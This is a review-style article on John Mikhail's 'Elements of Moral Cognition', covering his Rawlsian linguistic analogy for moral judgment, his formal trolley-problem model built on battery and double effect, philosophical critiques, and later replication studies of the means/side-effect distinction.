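# John Mikhail's "Elements of Moral Cognition" (2011): its claims and their reception

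## What does the book argue, and why does it start from Rawls?

*Elements of Moral Cognition* is a 2011 book by John Mikhail, a legal scholar and philosopher at Georgetown University, about how people judge whether an act is right or wrong. Mikhail argues that these judgments come from a moral grammar, a complex and largely unconscious system of rules, concepts and principles. People apply it to acts much as speakers apply the grammar of their language to sentences, quickly and confidently but mostly without being able to state the rules. The American political philosopher John Rawls had already drawn this comparison in a few pages of *A Theory of Justice* (1971), and Mikhail calls it Rawls's linguistic analogy.

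Mikhail first developed the idea in his 2000 doctoral dissertation at Cornell University. The book that grew from it has four parts. "Theory" explains the analogy and the linguistics behind it. "Empirical Adequacy" sets out a formal model of the rules and tests it on trolley problems, short scenarios in which someone can save several people from a runaway train only by an act that kills one. "Objections and Replies" answers philosophers who wrote about the analogy in the 1970s, and a brief conclusion looks ahead to a universal moral grammar.

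In a review of *Elements of Moral Cognition*, the philosopher Mark Phelan takes up Mikhail's own hint that the defence of Rawls is something of a cover story, and he thinks most readers will value the book's psychology more. But Rawls wanted moral theory to justify principles of justice as well as describe people's sense of justice. Linguistics cannot supply that aim, because a theory of grammar has no need to show that the rules of English are good rules. Much of the argument over the book concerns whether one theory can both describe and justify.

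### The framework from linguistics

The linguist Noam Chomsky organised the study of language around three questions: what someone who knows a language knows, how they come to know it, and how they use that knowledge. His answer to the first is a grammar in the speaker's mind. His answer to the second is universal grammar, an inborn starting state from which a child, hearing the speech of one community, develops the grammar of one language. Mikhail asks the same three questions about morality. Moral grammar takes the place of the speaker's grammar, and universal moral grammar is the theory of the inborn state from which it is said to develop. Mikhail acknowledges but sets aside the further questions of how the brain carries this out and how it evolved. Most of the book is about what moral knowledge consists of.

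Mikhail takes several distinctions from linguistics along with the questions. One is between competence, which is what a person knows, and performance, which is how the person uses that knowledge in behaviour. A father whose daughter has just lost a match may call a referee's fair decision an outrage. He can still tell fair decisions from unfair ones, but his temper has interfered with that ability. Rawls calls a judgment that reflects competence without such distortion a considered judgment, and in Mikhail's reading only considered judgments count as evidence about moral grammar.

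Operative principles are those that produce a person's judgments, and express principles are those the person states when explaining them. For example, many English speakers will say that a sentence must never end with a preposition, and then ask a friend "Who are you going with?" The rule they state is express, while the rules they used to form the question are operative, and few speakers could state them. A theory of moral grammar is meant to describe operative principles, so the reasons people give for their judgments cannot settle what it should contain.

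Theories also succeed at different levels. English speakers end "cats" with an *s* sound and "dogs" with a *z* sound. A list of plurals could match every observed case, but it would not include the plural of an invented noun such as "wug". A theory has descriptive adequacy if it correctly states the rule behind mature speakers' judgments, a rule that also covers "wug". It has explanatory adequacy if it also explains how children acquire that rule. Both are forms of empirical adequacy because both depend on facts about minds. For morality, Mikhail adds normative adequacy, which requires showing which moral principles are justified.

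### The argument for moral grammar

Chomsky's case for a mental grammar rests on a mismatch of size. Speakers can produce and assess an unlimited number of sentences that they have never met, and they do it with finite minds, so each mind must hold a finite recipe that builds the sentences out of words and patterns. The moral version runs in parallel:

1. A person can judge an unlimited number of new acts permissible or impermissible.
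2. The person's mind is finite, so it cannot hold a ready-made verdict for each act.
3. The mind must therefore hold a finite set of rules or principles that yields a verdict when the person meets a new act.

The thought has a long history. The book's third chapter, *The Basic Elements of Rawls' Linguistic Analogy* (Mikhail, 2011), opens with a passage in which David Hume reasons that the number of our duties is "in a manner" infinite, so we cannot have a separate original instinct for each one. Rawls made the argument in a single sentence, which Phelan suspects some readers will find underwhelming.

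The argument is hard to fault, but it shows only that people have some finite way of generalising. Someone who held just one principle, "do whatever leaves the most people alive", could also judge an endless supply of new acts. So, arguably, could someone who compared each new case with a stock of remembered ones. The claim that people's way of generalising is complex, unconscious and made of rules like those of grammar needs separate evidence.

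The argument also leaves open which rules people hold, which Mikhail tries to specify with his formal model, and how far people share them. Rawls supposed that the principles would be roughly the same for everyone who had reflected enough, or would divide along a few traditional lines. Mikhail is optimistic too, and thinks that moral systems differ less than languages do. Phelan replies that variation between individuals, as opposed to cultures, could still threaten a universal moral grammar. Finally, a finite set of rules might be innate or learned. Chomsky's case for innateness in language rests on how little evidence children get, and Phelan considers the book's lack of an extended discussion of the parallel argument for morality a substantial shortcoming.

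### Rawls as a moral psychologist

Most philosophers know *A Theory of Justice* as a work about how society should be arranged. It defends two principles, one giving everyone the most extensive equal liberties, the other allowing inequalities only where they benefit the worst off and attach to positions open to all. In section 9, though, Rawls says that moral theory, at least in its first stage, is the attempt to describe our sense of justice, and he compares this to describing a native speaker's sense of what is grammatical. He also warns that everyday moral precepts may not capture the principles behind that sense.

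Mikhail takes these remarks literally. He reads Rawls's moral theory as being about a mental object that is "internal, intensional, individual, and ideal". It is internal because it is in the mind, and individual because each person has one. "Intensional" means that the particular rules matter as well as the verdicts, since two people might reach all the same verdicts by different rules. "Ideal" means that the theorist abstracts from tiredness, bias and the like. Mikhail calls this object I-morality, in contrast to E-morality, which would be external to the mind and independent of it. He also holds that Rawls's early writings contain the beginnings of a scientific theory deeper and more rigorous than the work of Jean Piaget and Lawrence Kohlberg, the best-known psychologists of moral development.

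The claim covers only what Rawls wrote between 1950 and 1975, from his doctoral dissertation to the lecture *The Independence of Moral Theory*. His later work, which presents justice as something citizens with different moral outlooks could agree on politically, is therefore not evidence for or against the claim.

The reading is persuasive for Section 9. Mikhail (2011) points out in *Rawls' Concept of Reflective Equilibrium and Its Original Function* that Rawls's 1950 dissertation already divided ethical theory into explication, which describes people's judgments, and justification. Phelan expects philosophers to resist the stronger idea that Rawls's early work as a whole is primarily moral psychology, and they would have some reason to. By Mikhail's own account, most of *A Theory of Justice* works out which principles people would choose under fair conditions, which is an argument about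 which principles are justified.

### The critics of the analogy

R. M. Hare, an Oxford moral philosopher, objected that a moral theory tested against people's considered judgments is a kind of anthropology, since it reports what some group thinks, and the group may be wrong. Peter Singer, a utilitarian philosopher, similarly objected that the test is subjectivist, because what counts as valid will vary with whose judgments the theorist uses. He added that many of our intuitions may be leftovers of discarded religions and outdated customs, in which case a theory is no better for fitting them. Mikhail replies that Hare and Singer confuse two problems that Rawls kept separate, describing the moral sense and justifying moral principles. Considered judgments are evidence for the description. To justify principles, Rawls offered a further argument about choice under fair conditions.

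Thomas Nagel, reviewing Rawls in 1973, thought that the analogy broke down over authority. He argued that whatever native speakers agree on is English, but what ordinary people agree in condemning is not necessarily wrong. He also argued that a plausible ethical theory can change our moral intuitions, while a theory of grammar cannot change our sense of what is grammatical. Mikhail replies by distinguishing competence from performance. Linguists do not treat speakers' intuitions as decisive either; they treat them as evidence about competence, and memory limits or inattention can make that evidence unreliable. Reflection can also change linguistic judgments. Most readers at first reject the sentence "The horse raced past the barn fell", but many accept it once someone points out that it is about a horse that a rider raced past the barn.

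That answers Nagel's picture of linguistics but does less to answer the point about condemnation. If every English speaker's grammar allowed a construction, that would settle whether it was English, but slavery could still be wrong even if every slaveholder's moral grammar allowed it. Mikhail can accept this because a theory of moral grammar describes moral judgments without showing that they are correct, but his answer then depends more on the account of justification.

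In *Ronald Dworkin and the Distinction between I-Morality and E-Morality*, the book's ninth chapter, Mikhail (2011) counts the legal philosopher among the few early commentators with any enthusiasm for the analogy. Dworkin nonetheless distinguished two models of Rawls's method. On the "natural" model, moral convictions are like observations of a moral reality outside us. On the "constructive" model, they are materials from which people build a consistent public position, as judges build doctrine out of past cases. Dworkin thought that only the constructive model fitted Rawls, since Rawls lets people give up a conviction that no acceptable principle supports, whereas an astronomer may not drop an observation because it doesn't fit a theory. Mikhail replies that this choice of models mistakes what Rawls was studying, because Rawls treats convictions as evidence about I-morality, which belongs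 to the mind that produces them. A theorist who sets a conviction aside need not be hiding a fact about the moral world, since the conviction may have been a performance error.

### Can a description of our judgments justify moral principles?

All four replies depend on separating the description of moral competence from the justification of moral principles. Mikhail still proposes to link the two through reflective equilibrium, and he writes that the "descriptive takes precedence over the normative".

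Philosophers often use "reflective equilibrium" for a method of going back and forth between principles and judgments, adjusting each to the other. Mikhail insists that it is Rawls's technical term for a state of affairs. A person is in reflective equilibrium when principles and considered judgments coincide and the person understands both the principles and the premises from which they follow. In *A Theory of Justice* those premises describe the original position, an imagined situation in which people choose principles of justice without knowing their own talents, social position or aims in life.

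Mikhail finds three ideas about justification in this. A principle gains some presumptive support if it is descriptively adequate, meaning that it actually underlies mature people's judgments. It gains more if it belongs to a theory that also explains how people acquire it. It gains still more if one can prove, as a theorem about rational choice, that people in the right situation would adopt it. On this reading, reflective equilibrium expresses Rawls's assumption that a single set of principles can meet all three conditions.

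Dworkin's *The Original Position*, a 1973 essay that Mikhail discusses in his ninth chapter, poses a problem for this. It argues that principles must "support, and not merely account for" our judgments. If our ordinary moral convictions turned out to serve the purpose of keeping one class in power, that discovery would explain them very well, but it would also discredit them. A successful explanation can therefore lower a principle's standing as easily as raise it, depending on the explanation. Dworkin also doubted that imagined choices have authority of their own. If two poker players find the deck a card short, cancelling the hand is plainly fair, and the fact that both would have agreed to it beforehand adds nothing to its fairness. On this view, the original position needs an independent argument to support it, and so does Mikhail's appeal to rational choice.

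Florian Demont's *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions* (2013) is the most direct attack, though it grants both the Chomskyan framework and the reading of Rawls for the sake of argument. A computational theory may settle what our intuitions are, Demont writes, but anyone can still ask whether those intuitions are good or bad. Reflective equilibrium does not answer that question, because it only matches principles with judgments, and any "ought" must already have been in them. So Demont looks for the place in the formal model where the "ought" arises. Labelling a death a bad effect is not enough, since it does not yet establish what anyone should do. The prohibition enters only when Mikhail introduces legal wrongs such as battery, which is touching someone without consent. Demont then asks how a theory of mental processes can justify using a legal definition. If the concept of battery is innate,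 it is hard to imagine how anyone could verify that a small child grasps "express, implied or hypothetical consent". But if people absorb the concept from their surroundings, the internal computation did not generate the "ought".

Two questions are mixed together here. The first is a psychological question about how a mind that takes in plain facts arrives at the thought "that is forbidden". Mikhail can answer that the mind already holds rules about what is forbidden and applies them to the facts. That answer doesn't derive an "ought" from an "is", though where the rules come from still needs explaining. The second question is whether the act really is forbidden, and Demont is right that we can't learn this from any description of the computation.

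Philipp Schwind (2017), in *Ethical intuitionism and the linguistic analogy*, shows how one could defensibly link facts about moral belief to facts about duty. He uses Mikhail's results to test the theory of W. D. Ross, who held that the convictions of mature people are the data of ethics. Schwind argues that Ross's followers consult considered judgments because they think mature, careful people are well placed to see what is right, so they do not infer duties directly from beliefs. A descriptive theory then helps by stating exactly what such people think. But Schwind concedes that the premise that these people are well placed needs its own defence. Mikhail's presumptive justification needs the same premise, and Singer's suspicion about the origins of our intuitions puts it in doubt.

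Demont makes two further complaints. The first is that the psychologists who build the theory also decide which judgments count as considered, so they may end up admitting only the data that fit. It is fair to ask for criteria fixed in advance, and Mikhail does offer some. The judgments should be spontaneous, stable and confident, and come from people with no stake in the case. The second complaint appeals to the halting problem, the theorem that no general procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever finish. Demont infers that a computational theory could never capture a rational person's knowledge of having a definite intuition about a case. The theorem does not support this, because it only rules out a single test that works for all programs. One can still prove that a particular program which works through a short description in a fixed number of steps always finishes.

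The relation between describing and justifying came up again in 2013, when the *Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* held a symposium on the book with three commentaries, one of them by the philosopher David Enoch. According to the announcement Mikhail wrote, *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies* (2013), he used his reply to discuss how descriptive ethics, normative ethics and metaethics (the study of what moral claims are and how anyone could justify them) relate to each other, and whether Rawls was a moral psychologist.

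### Reception

Phelan found the book "both enlightening and frustrating". It has twenty-three epigraphs for ten chapters, and he feared that many readers would give up halfway, which he thought would be a mistake. He called the explanation of Chomsky concise and accurate, and the account of moral grammar insightful but ultimately unsatisfying. The other commentaries in the Jerusalem symposium were by Aaron Zimmerman and by Emmanuel Chemla, Paul Egré and Philippe Schlenker. Much of Mikhail's reply concerned whether other researchers can replicate the trolley results, whether any moral principles are innate, and what part probability plays in moral judgment.

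## How does the model turn a story into a verdict?

In one of Mikhail's trolley problems, Hank, a bystander, sees a runaway train heading for five workers. He can throw a switch that turns the train onto a side track, where it will kill one man. In another, Ian is on a footbridge above the track beside a large man. Ian can throw the man in front of the train, which will kill the man but slow the train enough for the five to escape. Most people judge that Hank may throw the switch and that Ian may not throw the man, though each act kills one person and saves five.

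The wording of the stories doesn't explain the difference. Both describe a train, some people and what will happen to them, but neither specifies whether the man's death is a means of saving the five or a side effect, or whether he would object to what happens to him. If people's verdicts depend on such facts, their minds must supply them. Mikhail calls this lack of information the poverty of the perceptual stimulus, and he proposes a three-part theory of how the mind fills it in. Deontic rules specify which acts are forbidden, permitted or required. They apply to structural descriptions, which are mental analyses of an act into its causes, effects, means, ends and side effects. Conversion rules build a structural description out of what a person reads or sees. The book's sixth chapter, *Moral Grammar and Intuitive Jurisprudence*, presents the theory formally (Mikhail, 2011).

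### The deontic rules

The model needs only one basic moral notion, "forbidden". An act is permissible if it is not forbidden, and obligatory if failing to do it is forbidden. Under a principle of natural liberty, any act that no rule forbids is permissible, so the rules give a verdict on every act.

The model's verdicts on trolley problems depend mainly on the prohibitions of battery and homicide. Homicide is killing a person, and battery is touching someone without consent. Nobody asks the man on the bridge for his consent, so the model relies on whether he would have given it. Unless there is evidence to the contrary, people infer that he would refuse, because he wants to stay alive.

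Mikhail has since tightened the definition of battery. Mikhail (2013), in *Any Animal Whatever*, explains that his early work used a formula from the legal scholar William Prosser, which covered any contact that the person had not permitted and the law did not otherwise excuse. The formula left out two things: the contact has to be harmful, and it has to come from something the agent does, as opposed to something the agent fails to do. His revised definition of harmful battery has five elements:

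- a voluntary act
- an intention to cause harmful or offensive contact
- harmful contact
- no consent
- no privilege, such as self-defence.

The first three make up what lawyers call the prima facie case, which is enough to show a wrong unless the accused has a defence. The last two rule out defences.

The rescue principle forbids letting someone die or suffer other serious harm when one could easily prevent it without endangering oneself or breaking a more basic rule. It doesn't require Ian to throw the man, because throwing him would break a more basic rule.

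For acts that put people or things at risk, Mikhail adapts a calculus from Henry Terry, an American legal scholar who wrote about negligence in 1915. It has five variables, which in Hank's case take these values:

| Variable | What it measures | Hank's case |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude of the risk | How likely the act is to cause the harm | Almost certain |
| Value of the principal object | The worth of what the act endangers | One life |
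| Value of the collateral object | The worth of what the agent is trying to secure | Five lives |
| Utility of the risk | How likely the act is to secure it | Almost certain |
| Necessity of the risk | How likely the agent is to lose it without the act | Almost certain |

With all three probabilities close to one, the calculus compares one life with five. That comparison favours Hank's act and Ian's equally, so something else in the model must distinguish them.

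That is the job of the principle of double effect. It can justify an act that would otherwise count as forbidden battery or homicide, provided that the act meets all of these conditions, which Phelan quotes from the book:

1. The agent does not directly intend the prohibited act itself.
2. The agent directly intends the good effects but not the bad ones.
3. The good effects outweigh the bad ones.
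4. No morally preferable alternative is available.

The third and fourth conditions hold for both Ian and Hank, so the difference must lie in what each of them intends, which neither story states outright.

### How one act brings about another

When Hank throws the switch, he also turns the train, saves five people and kills one. Mikhail treats these as separate acts, each with its own description, and draws them as an act tree, an idea he takes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman. Two relations connect the acts in a tree.

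K-generation is knowingly bringing about one act by doing another. As Phelan reports the definition, a person's first act K-generates a second if the two are not equivalent and the first precedes and results in the second. Mikhail adds the knowledge condition separately, by assuming that each agent in his stories causes and knows the effects specified in the story.

I-generation is the narrower relation, in which the agent intentionally brings about one act by another. Hank knowingly kills the man by turning the train, but he turns it in order to save the five, so the saving is I-generated and the killing is only K-generated. The model uses this distinction to define the terms of double effect. The end is the last act in the chain of intended acts, and the means are the earlier ones. A side effect is something the agent knowingly brings about without intending it.

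### The five steps

The conversion rules build the act tree in five steps. Mikhail supposes that people go through them quickly and unconsciously.

The mind first works out the story's **temporal structure** by putting the events in order. Ian touches the man, throws him off the bridge, and causes the train to hit him, and then the five escape. Hank throws the switch and turns the train, which puts the five out of danger before the train hits the man on the side track.

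**Causal structure.** The mind then works out which events cause which, using background knowledge as well as the order of events. Hank turns the train, which has two separate results. The five live because the train leaves their track, and the man dies because it enters his. In Ian's case there is a single causal path, in which the train hits the man and this saves the five.

The model next adds **moral structure** by labeling effects as good or bad. A person's death is bad, and preventing a death is good. The two stories get the same labels at this step, since each has one death and five rescues.

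The **intentional structure** still has to be inferred, because the story doesn't state what the agent is trying to do. Mikhail proposes that people apply a presumption of innocence. Without evidence to the contrary, they assume that the agent is "a person of good will who pursues good and avoids evil". For both Hank and Ian, they therefore take saving the five as the end and the man's death as a side effect. They count whatever the agent does to bring about the end as a means.

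**Deontic structure.** Finally, the mind picks out the events that are legal wrongs, such as battery and homicide, and uses the earlier steps to classify each as an end, a means or a side effect. Ian commits battery three times, when he touches the man, throws him and causes the train to hit him, and each battery is a means to the rescue. Hank throws the switch and turns the train, which are neutral acts, and the battery and homicide that result are side effects.

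The table shows the resulting trees, along with one for Victor, who drops a large man from a footbridge by throwing a switch, without touching him.

| Agent | Means | End | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hank | Throws the switch, turns the train | Saves the five | The train hits the man (battery), the man dies (homicide) |
| Ian | Touches the man (battery), throws him off the bridge (battery), causes the train to hit him (battery) | Saves the five | The man dies (homicide) |
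| Victor | Throws the switch, drops the man off the bridge (battery), causes the train to hit him (battery) | Saves the five | The man dies (homicide) |

The trees for Hank and Ian differ in where they place the collision between the train and the man. In Hank's tree, the collision is on a side branch, because his plan would work just as well if the side track were empty. It is on the main line of Ian's tree because he couldn't stop the train without the man on the bridge.

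The last step is to apply the rules. Hank commits a battery and a homicide, but he intends neither, saving five outweighs killing one, and doing nothing would be worse. Double effect therefore justifies his act. Ian intends the batteries, because they are his means of saving the five. This fails the first condition, so double effect does not justify his act, and the prohibition of battery makes it impermissible.

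The verdict depends heavily on the presumption of good will. Suppose the story added that Hank hated the man on the side track and threw the switch to get rid of him. The order of events, their causes and the number of deaths would stay the same. But killing the man would now be Hank's end, so the principle of double effect would no longer justify throwing the switch.

Demont objects to the presumption of good will. Mikhail connects it with an "innate instinct" to pursue good and avoid evil, and Demont infers that wrongdoers must have defective instincts and that we should therefore treat them instead of punishing them. But the conversion rules describe the person judging, who can start by assuming good will and drop the assumption when the evidence goes against it. Courts likewise presume that a defendant is innocent without supposing that the guilty are ill. The objection has some force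 against Mikhail's remark about instinct, but the model doesn't depend on that remark.

### Is the death on the footbridge a side effect?

Demont also works through the footbridge case himself and classifies the man's death as a side effect of throwing him. This agrees with the book's act tree, although philosophers use the case as a standard example of harming someone as a means. The collision slows the train, and the death is a further result of the collision, so the five would still escape if the man somehow survived. Ian commits battery as a means of saving them.

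Demont makes a mistake in a footnote, where he allows that someone may throw a man off the bridge if the battery and the killing are side effects of stopping the train. In the book's tree, the battery cannot be a side effect, because it is how Ian stops the train.

Relying on battery helps Mikhail with an old problem for double effect. A defender of Ian could argue that he never intended the man to die and only wanted a heavy body on the track. Mikhail can accept this and still condemn the act, because Ian certainly intended the contact.

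It also creates a difficulty, because batteries can be trivial. Suppose Hank can reach the switch only by shoving a bystander aside and bruising his arm. The shove is a means of saving the five, so the model would seem to forbid it. Mikhail could reply that a reasonable person would consent to a bruise to save five lives, so the shove is not battery. But if the bystander says "don't touch me", he has refused consent, and most of us would still think Hank may shove him. To allow this, the model needs a further rule about when a large benefit excuses a small intended wrong, perhaps a privilege like the one in Mikhail's later definition of battery.

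### What do people think the agent knows?

Phelan's more damaging objection concerns K-generation. Sam, hitting a ball off a tee for the first time, breaks a neighbour's window. Hitting the ball was a different act from breaking the window, came before it, and resulted in it. By the definition, Sam knowingly broke the window, yet nobody would think so, because Sam had no idea the ball could go that far.

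Mikhail avoids such cases by assuming that his agents know what their acts will do. Phelan replies that this is part of what a theory of moral judgment has to explain. The verdicts come from the people who read the stories, and depend on what those readers believe the agent knows. If some readers don't think Ian knew an effect would follow, they won't think he brought it about intentionally, and the model will have assigned them the wrong tree.

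This could affect the main comparison. Readers can easily believe that a switch will turn a train, but they may well doubt that one man's body could slow it, or that Ian could be sure it would. Terry's calculus can include such doubts in the variable for the utility of the risk. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that a reader gives Ian's plan a one in ten chance of working and simply multiplies. The expected gain is then half a life (a tenth of five), against the near-certain loss of one. That reader would condemn Ian because the good effects no longer outweigh the bad, regardless of the distinction between means and side effects. So Ian's case supports the model's explanation only if readers accept the story's facts about the train.

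### Three batteries or two?

Only 10% of participants judged Ian's act permissible, while 37% said the same of Victor's. Doubts about whether a body can slow a train would not explain the difference, since both men rely on the same kind of obstacle. The model correctly yields the majority verdict in both cases, because both men commit battery as a means, but it is less clear how it could explain the 27-point gap.

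Phelan considers whether people judge Victor more leniently because he commits only two batteries while Ian commits three. He doubts this explanation because, to count the third battery, people would have to accept that Ian knows that touching the man causes a further effect, the battery. Phelan finds this implausible, and without it each agent commits two batteries, so the difference in judgments remains unexplained.

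Mikhail has a fair answer here. Ian knows he is putting his hands on a man who has not agreed to it. He doesn't need to think of this as battery, because in the model the observer applies that label.

Another weakness of the explanation is that none of the deontic rules makes three batteries worse than two. One battery is enough to break the prohibition, so Mikhail would need an extra principle to explain why the number of batteries affects the share of people who condemn the act. And if battery requires harmful contact, as in his revised definition, Ian's first touch probably doesn't count, since laying hands on someone does no injury by itself. That leaves Ian and Victor with two batteries each again. Mikhail could still count the touch as offensive battery, the legal category for contact that does no harm but insults a person's dignity, such as spitting in someone's face. But then the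 extra battery is Ian's use of his hands, so comparing Ian with Victor cannot show whether people are responding to the number of batteries or recoiling from hands-on violence.

### Could a computer follow the steps?

Laying out the steps does not seem to strengthen Demont's appeal to the halting problem, because most of them clearly end. Ian's tree contains five acts, which make ten pairs. A program could check each pair for order and cause, label the effects, mark the wrongs, apply a short list of rules and stop. The use of background knowledge is open-ended, because someone could wonder forever about trains and footbridges. But a program can have a time limit, after which it returns no verdict. People sometimes reach no verdict either, even when they understand a trolley problem perfectly well.

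Mikhail also does not specify the steps fully enough for anyone to program them. *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect* (2017) credits him with one of the first careful treatments of the doctrine, but concludes that his treatment, despite its symbols, is not formal enough to automate. In the causal step, for example, a person reading about Ian knows that a large body might slow a train, but the model has no procedure for finding this out, so a programmer would have to enter it by hand. The programmer would also have to enter what the agent knows and what the man would consent to. Mikhail presents the model as provisional, and Phelan gives him credit for being open about how incomplete it is. But whoever fills in those details for a new case can choose them with the expected verdict in mind. The model will be easier to test when someone fixes the act tree without knowing how people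 judge the case.

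## Are moral judgments as regular, and their principles as unconscious, as the book says?

Mikhail's own evidence comes from six experiments, which he describes in the book's appendix (Mikhail 2011). He ran them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology between 1995 and 1999 with Cristina Sorrentino and the developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. The three first presented findings in 1998, the same year their *Toward a Universal Moral Grammar* set out the aims of the research. Mikhail wrote up the experiments in a 2002 manuscript, *Aspects of the Theory of Moral Cognition*, which circulated for years, so other researchers were testing his results before the book came out.

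Participants read a short story and said whether it was morally permissible for the agent to act. The book uses twelve of these stories to test different parts of the model. In one, someone throws a man out of a train's path, which injures him but saves his life. According to the model, people infer that he would consent. In another, the man at the switch acts out of hatred for the person on the side track. Phelan grants that the model fits the majority's answers to the stories very well. But some of those majorities are very small, and the model depends on them.

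### Ned and Oscar

The cases of Hank and Ian alone cannot show that people follow the principle of double effect. Ian uses the man on the bridge as a means, but he also makes physical contact with him, and he creates a new danger, while Hank only redirects an existing one. People could be reacting to any of these differences. Mikhail therefore needs two stories that differ only in whether the harm is a means or a side effect.

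Ned stands at a switch that can send a runaway train onto a side track, which later rejoins the main track ahead of five men. A heavy man is on the side track. The train would kill him, but hitting him would slow it enough for the five to escape before it reached them. Oscar has the same choice, except that a heavy object behind the man would slow the train instead. Ned needs the train to hit the man, while Oscar's plan would work even if the man weren't there. Under the model, Ned's act is therefore impermissible and Oscar's is permissible. In the book's data, 52% of participants judged Ned's act impermissible and 62% judged Oscar's permissible.

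Mikhail takes the more common answer to each story as the considered judgment. He calls this a "simplifying assumption", and Phelan thinks it is dubious. The two sets of answers look much more like each other than like the answers about Ian or Hank, yet the model treats one act as forbidden and the other as permitted. Phelan contrasts this with linguistics, where researchers can usually rely on their own sense of what is grammatical because other speakers overwhelmingly share it. If 48% of English speakers accepted a sentence, a linguist would hesitate to record it as ungrammatical.

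Mikhail's 2013 reply to Aaron Zimmerman and the other commentators discussed the role of idealisation and statistical data, among other topics, according to *Symposium on "Elements of Moral Cognition" in Jerusalem Review of Legal Studies*. Some idealisation is reasonable here, because readers get distracted, misread the story, or don't believe that a man's body could slow a train. A 62% majority could come from people who all hold the same rule and often misapply it, or from a population in which only some people hold the rule, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

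In *Syntactic Structures* (1957), Chomsky described how linguists handle doubtful cases. They build the grammar on sentences that speakers clearly accept or reject, then use it to classify the rest. Mikhail could likewise build his model on the Hank and Ian cases and use it to classify Ned's. But then people's answers about Ned would no longer be evidence for the model, and he needs that evidence because the Hank and Ian cases alone don't distinguish double effect from a simple aversion to pushing people.

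The majority rule at least avoids Demont's charge that theorists admit only data that fit their theories, because anyone can apply it without knowing what the model predicts. In a larger sample, the rule produced results that contradicted the model.

### What larger samples found

In *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, Hauser, Cushman, Mikhail and two colleagues (2007) presented Ned's and Oscar's stories, along with versions of Hank's and Ian's, to about 5,000 visitors to a website. They compared only each person's answer to the first story, so that no earlier story could influence the result. In the easier pair, the versions of Hank's and Ian's stories, 89% said it was permissible for Denise, a passenger, to turn the train, and 11% said it was permissible for Frank to shove a man off a footbridge. The figure was 72% for Oscar and 56% for Ned.

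Most people in this sample thought that Ned may throw the switch, and the full margin of error, from 53% to 59%, is above half. By the book's own rule, the considered judgment is now that Ned's act is permissible, but the model classifies it as forbidden.

The comparison between the two stories held up better than the verdict on Ned. In *Many Labs 2* (2018), Richard Klein and many collaborators repeated 28 well-known psychological findings in laboratories around the world, including both comparisons. Among nearly 7,000 people, 71% allowed the agent to turn the train and 17% allowed him to push the man. Nearly 8,000 people judged either Ned or Oscar, and the gap between those stories was again much smaller.

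| Study | Ned's act permissible | Oscar's act permissible | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mikhail's book | 48% | 62% | 14 points |
| Hauser and colleagues | 56% | 72% | 16 points |
| *Many Labs 2* | 53% | 64% | 11 points |

The difference is in the same direction each time, and with samples of this size the later two results are very unlikely to be due to chance. But a gap of 11 points could arise if only one reader in nine cared whether the man was a means or a side effect. The gap is evidence that harming someone as a means seems somewhat worse to some people, but not that most people hold a rule forbidding it.

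Another result from Hauser and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Of the people who judged both Ned and Oscar in a single session, only 5.8% gave different verdicts. The researchers suggest that people repeated their first answer because the stories looked so alike. That may be right, but people may instead have seen the one difference between the stories and thought it didn't matter.

### The trouble with the loop

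Philosophers call Ned's story a loop case, after the shape of the track. Several researchers have failed to find the effect that Mikhail reported, and May (2014) reviews their attempts in *Moral Judgment and Deontology*. In an experiment by Michael Waldmann and Jörn Dieterich, people tended to allow the agent to turn the train in a loop case, and judged it no differently from an ordinary switch case. The victims in their stories were injured rather than killed, so the experiment did not exactly repeat Mikhail's. Joshua Greene and colleagues stayed much closer to Mikhail's stories and used a fine-grained scale, which should have detected small differences. People found both acts acceptable, with no statistically significant difference between them. Zimmerman reported similar results, which helps to explain why Mikhail's reply to him also discussed replication.

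Waldmann and Dieterich suspected that the wording influenced readers' judgments. In the text that Hauser and colleagues used, Ned sees a heavy object on the side track, and readers then learn that "the heavy object is a man". Oscar's victim is a man standing in front of a heavy object. Readers might recoil from Ned's act partly because the story has just described a person as a thing. Also, only Oscar's story mentions that the driver fainted and that the train is "rushing toward the five men", which makes his rescue sound more urgent. *Many Labs 2* repeated the original comparison, so its large sample doesn't rule out these explanations.

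However, May points out that a study with too few participants can miss an effect. A gap of 11 points is easy to miss with a few dozen people per story. The most likely explanation for the mixed record is that the effect exists but is small, and that the wording accounts for some of it.

### Does the effect survive without physical contact?

*The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition* (2017), a meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Joshua May, pooled the results of 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants. Overall, people judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect. But the size of the difference depended mainly on whether the agent harmed the victim through personal contact, as Ian does, and it was much smaller without such contact.

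In the book's data, 48% of people allow Ned's act and only 10% allow Ian's. This is awkward for Mikhail, because both men commit battery as a means. If the rule against intentional battery explained most of people's judgments, the two acts should provoke similar reactions. May, citing Phelan, makes the same complaint about the 2007 study. Double effect applies in the same way to both pairs of stories, so the gap between Ned and Oscar shouldn't be so much smaller than the gap between Denise and Frank.

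May suggests a weaker principle, that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect, other things being equal. It fits experiments outside the loop cases, several of which found a small difference of this kind. But it creates a problem for the book, because a principle that makes an act somewhat worse doesn't determine whether the act is forbidden. Many of these experiments also asked people to rate acts on a scale, so a small shift in the ratings may change hardly anyone's judgment of whether an act is forbidden. May adds that most of the experiments showed participants both cases in each pair, which could prompt people to give the answers the researchers wanted.

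### Judgments in other countries

Hauser and colleagues found the gap between Denise and Frank in all 36 groups they tested, divided by religion, age, education and nationality, among other traits. They concluded that these differences between people matter surprisingly little. Their sample limits that conclusion, because everyone took the test in English and 2,218 of the 2,646 people who judged Denise or Frank were American. For Ned and Oscar, they had too few people from other countries to compare judgments by nationality.

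For *Universals and Variations in Moral Decisions Made in 42 Countries by 70,000 Participants* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues posted three dilemmas in ten languages on a public website. On average across countries, 81% of people endorsed sacrificing one person in the switch case, 72% in a loop case and 51% in the footbridge case. The order was the same in all 42 countries. Since nobody touches the victim in the switch or loop case, the nine-point difference between them is further evidence that the effect occurs without contact, though it is again small.

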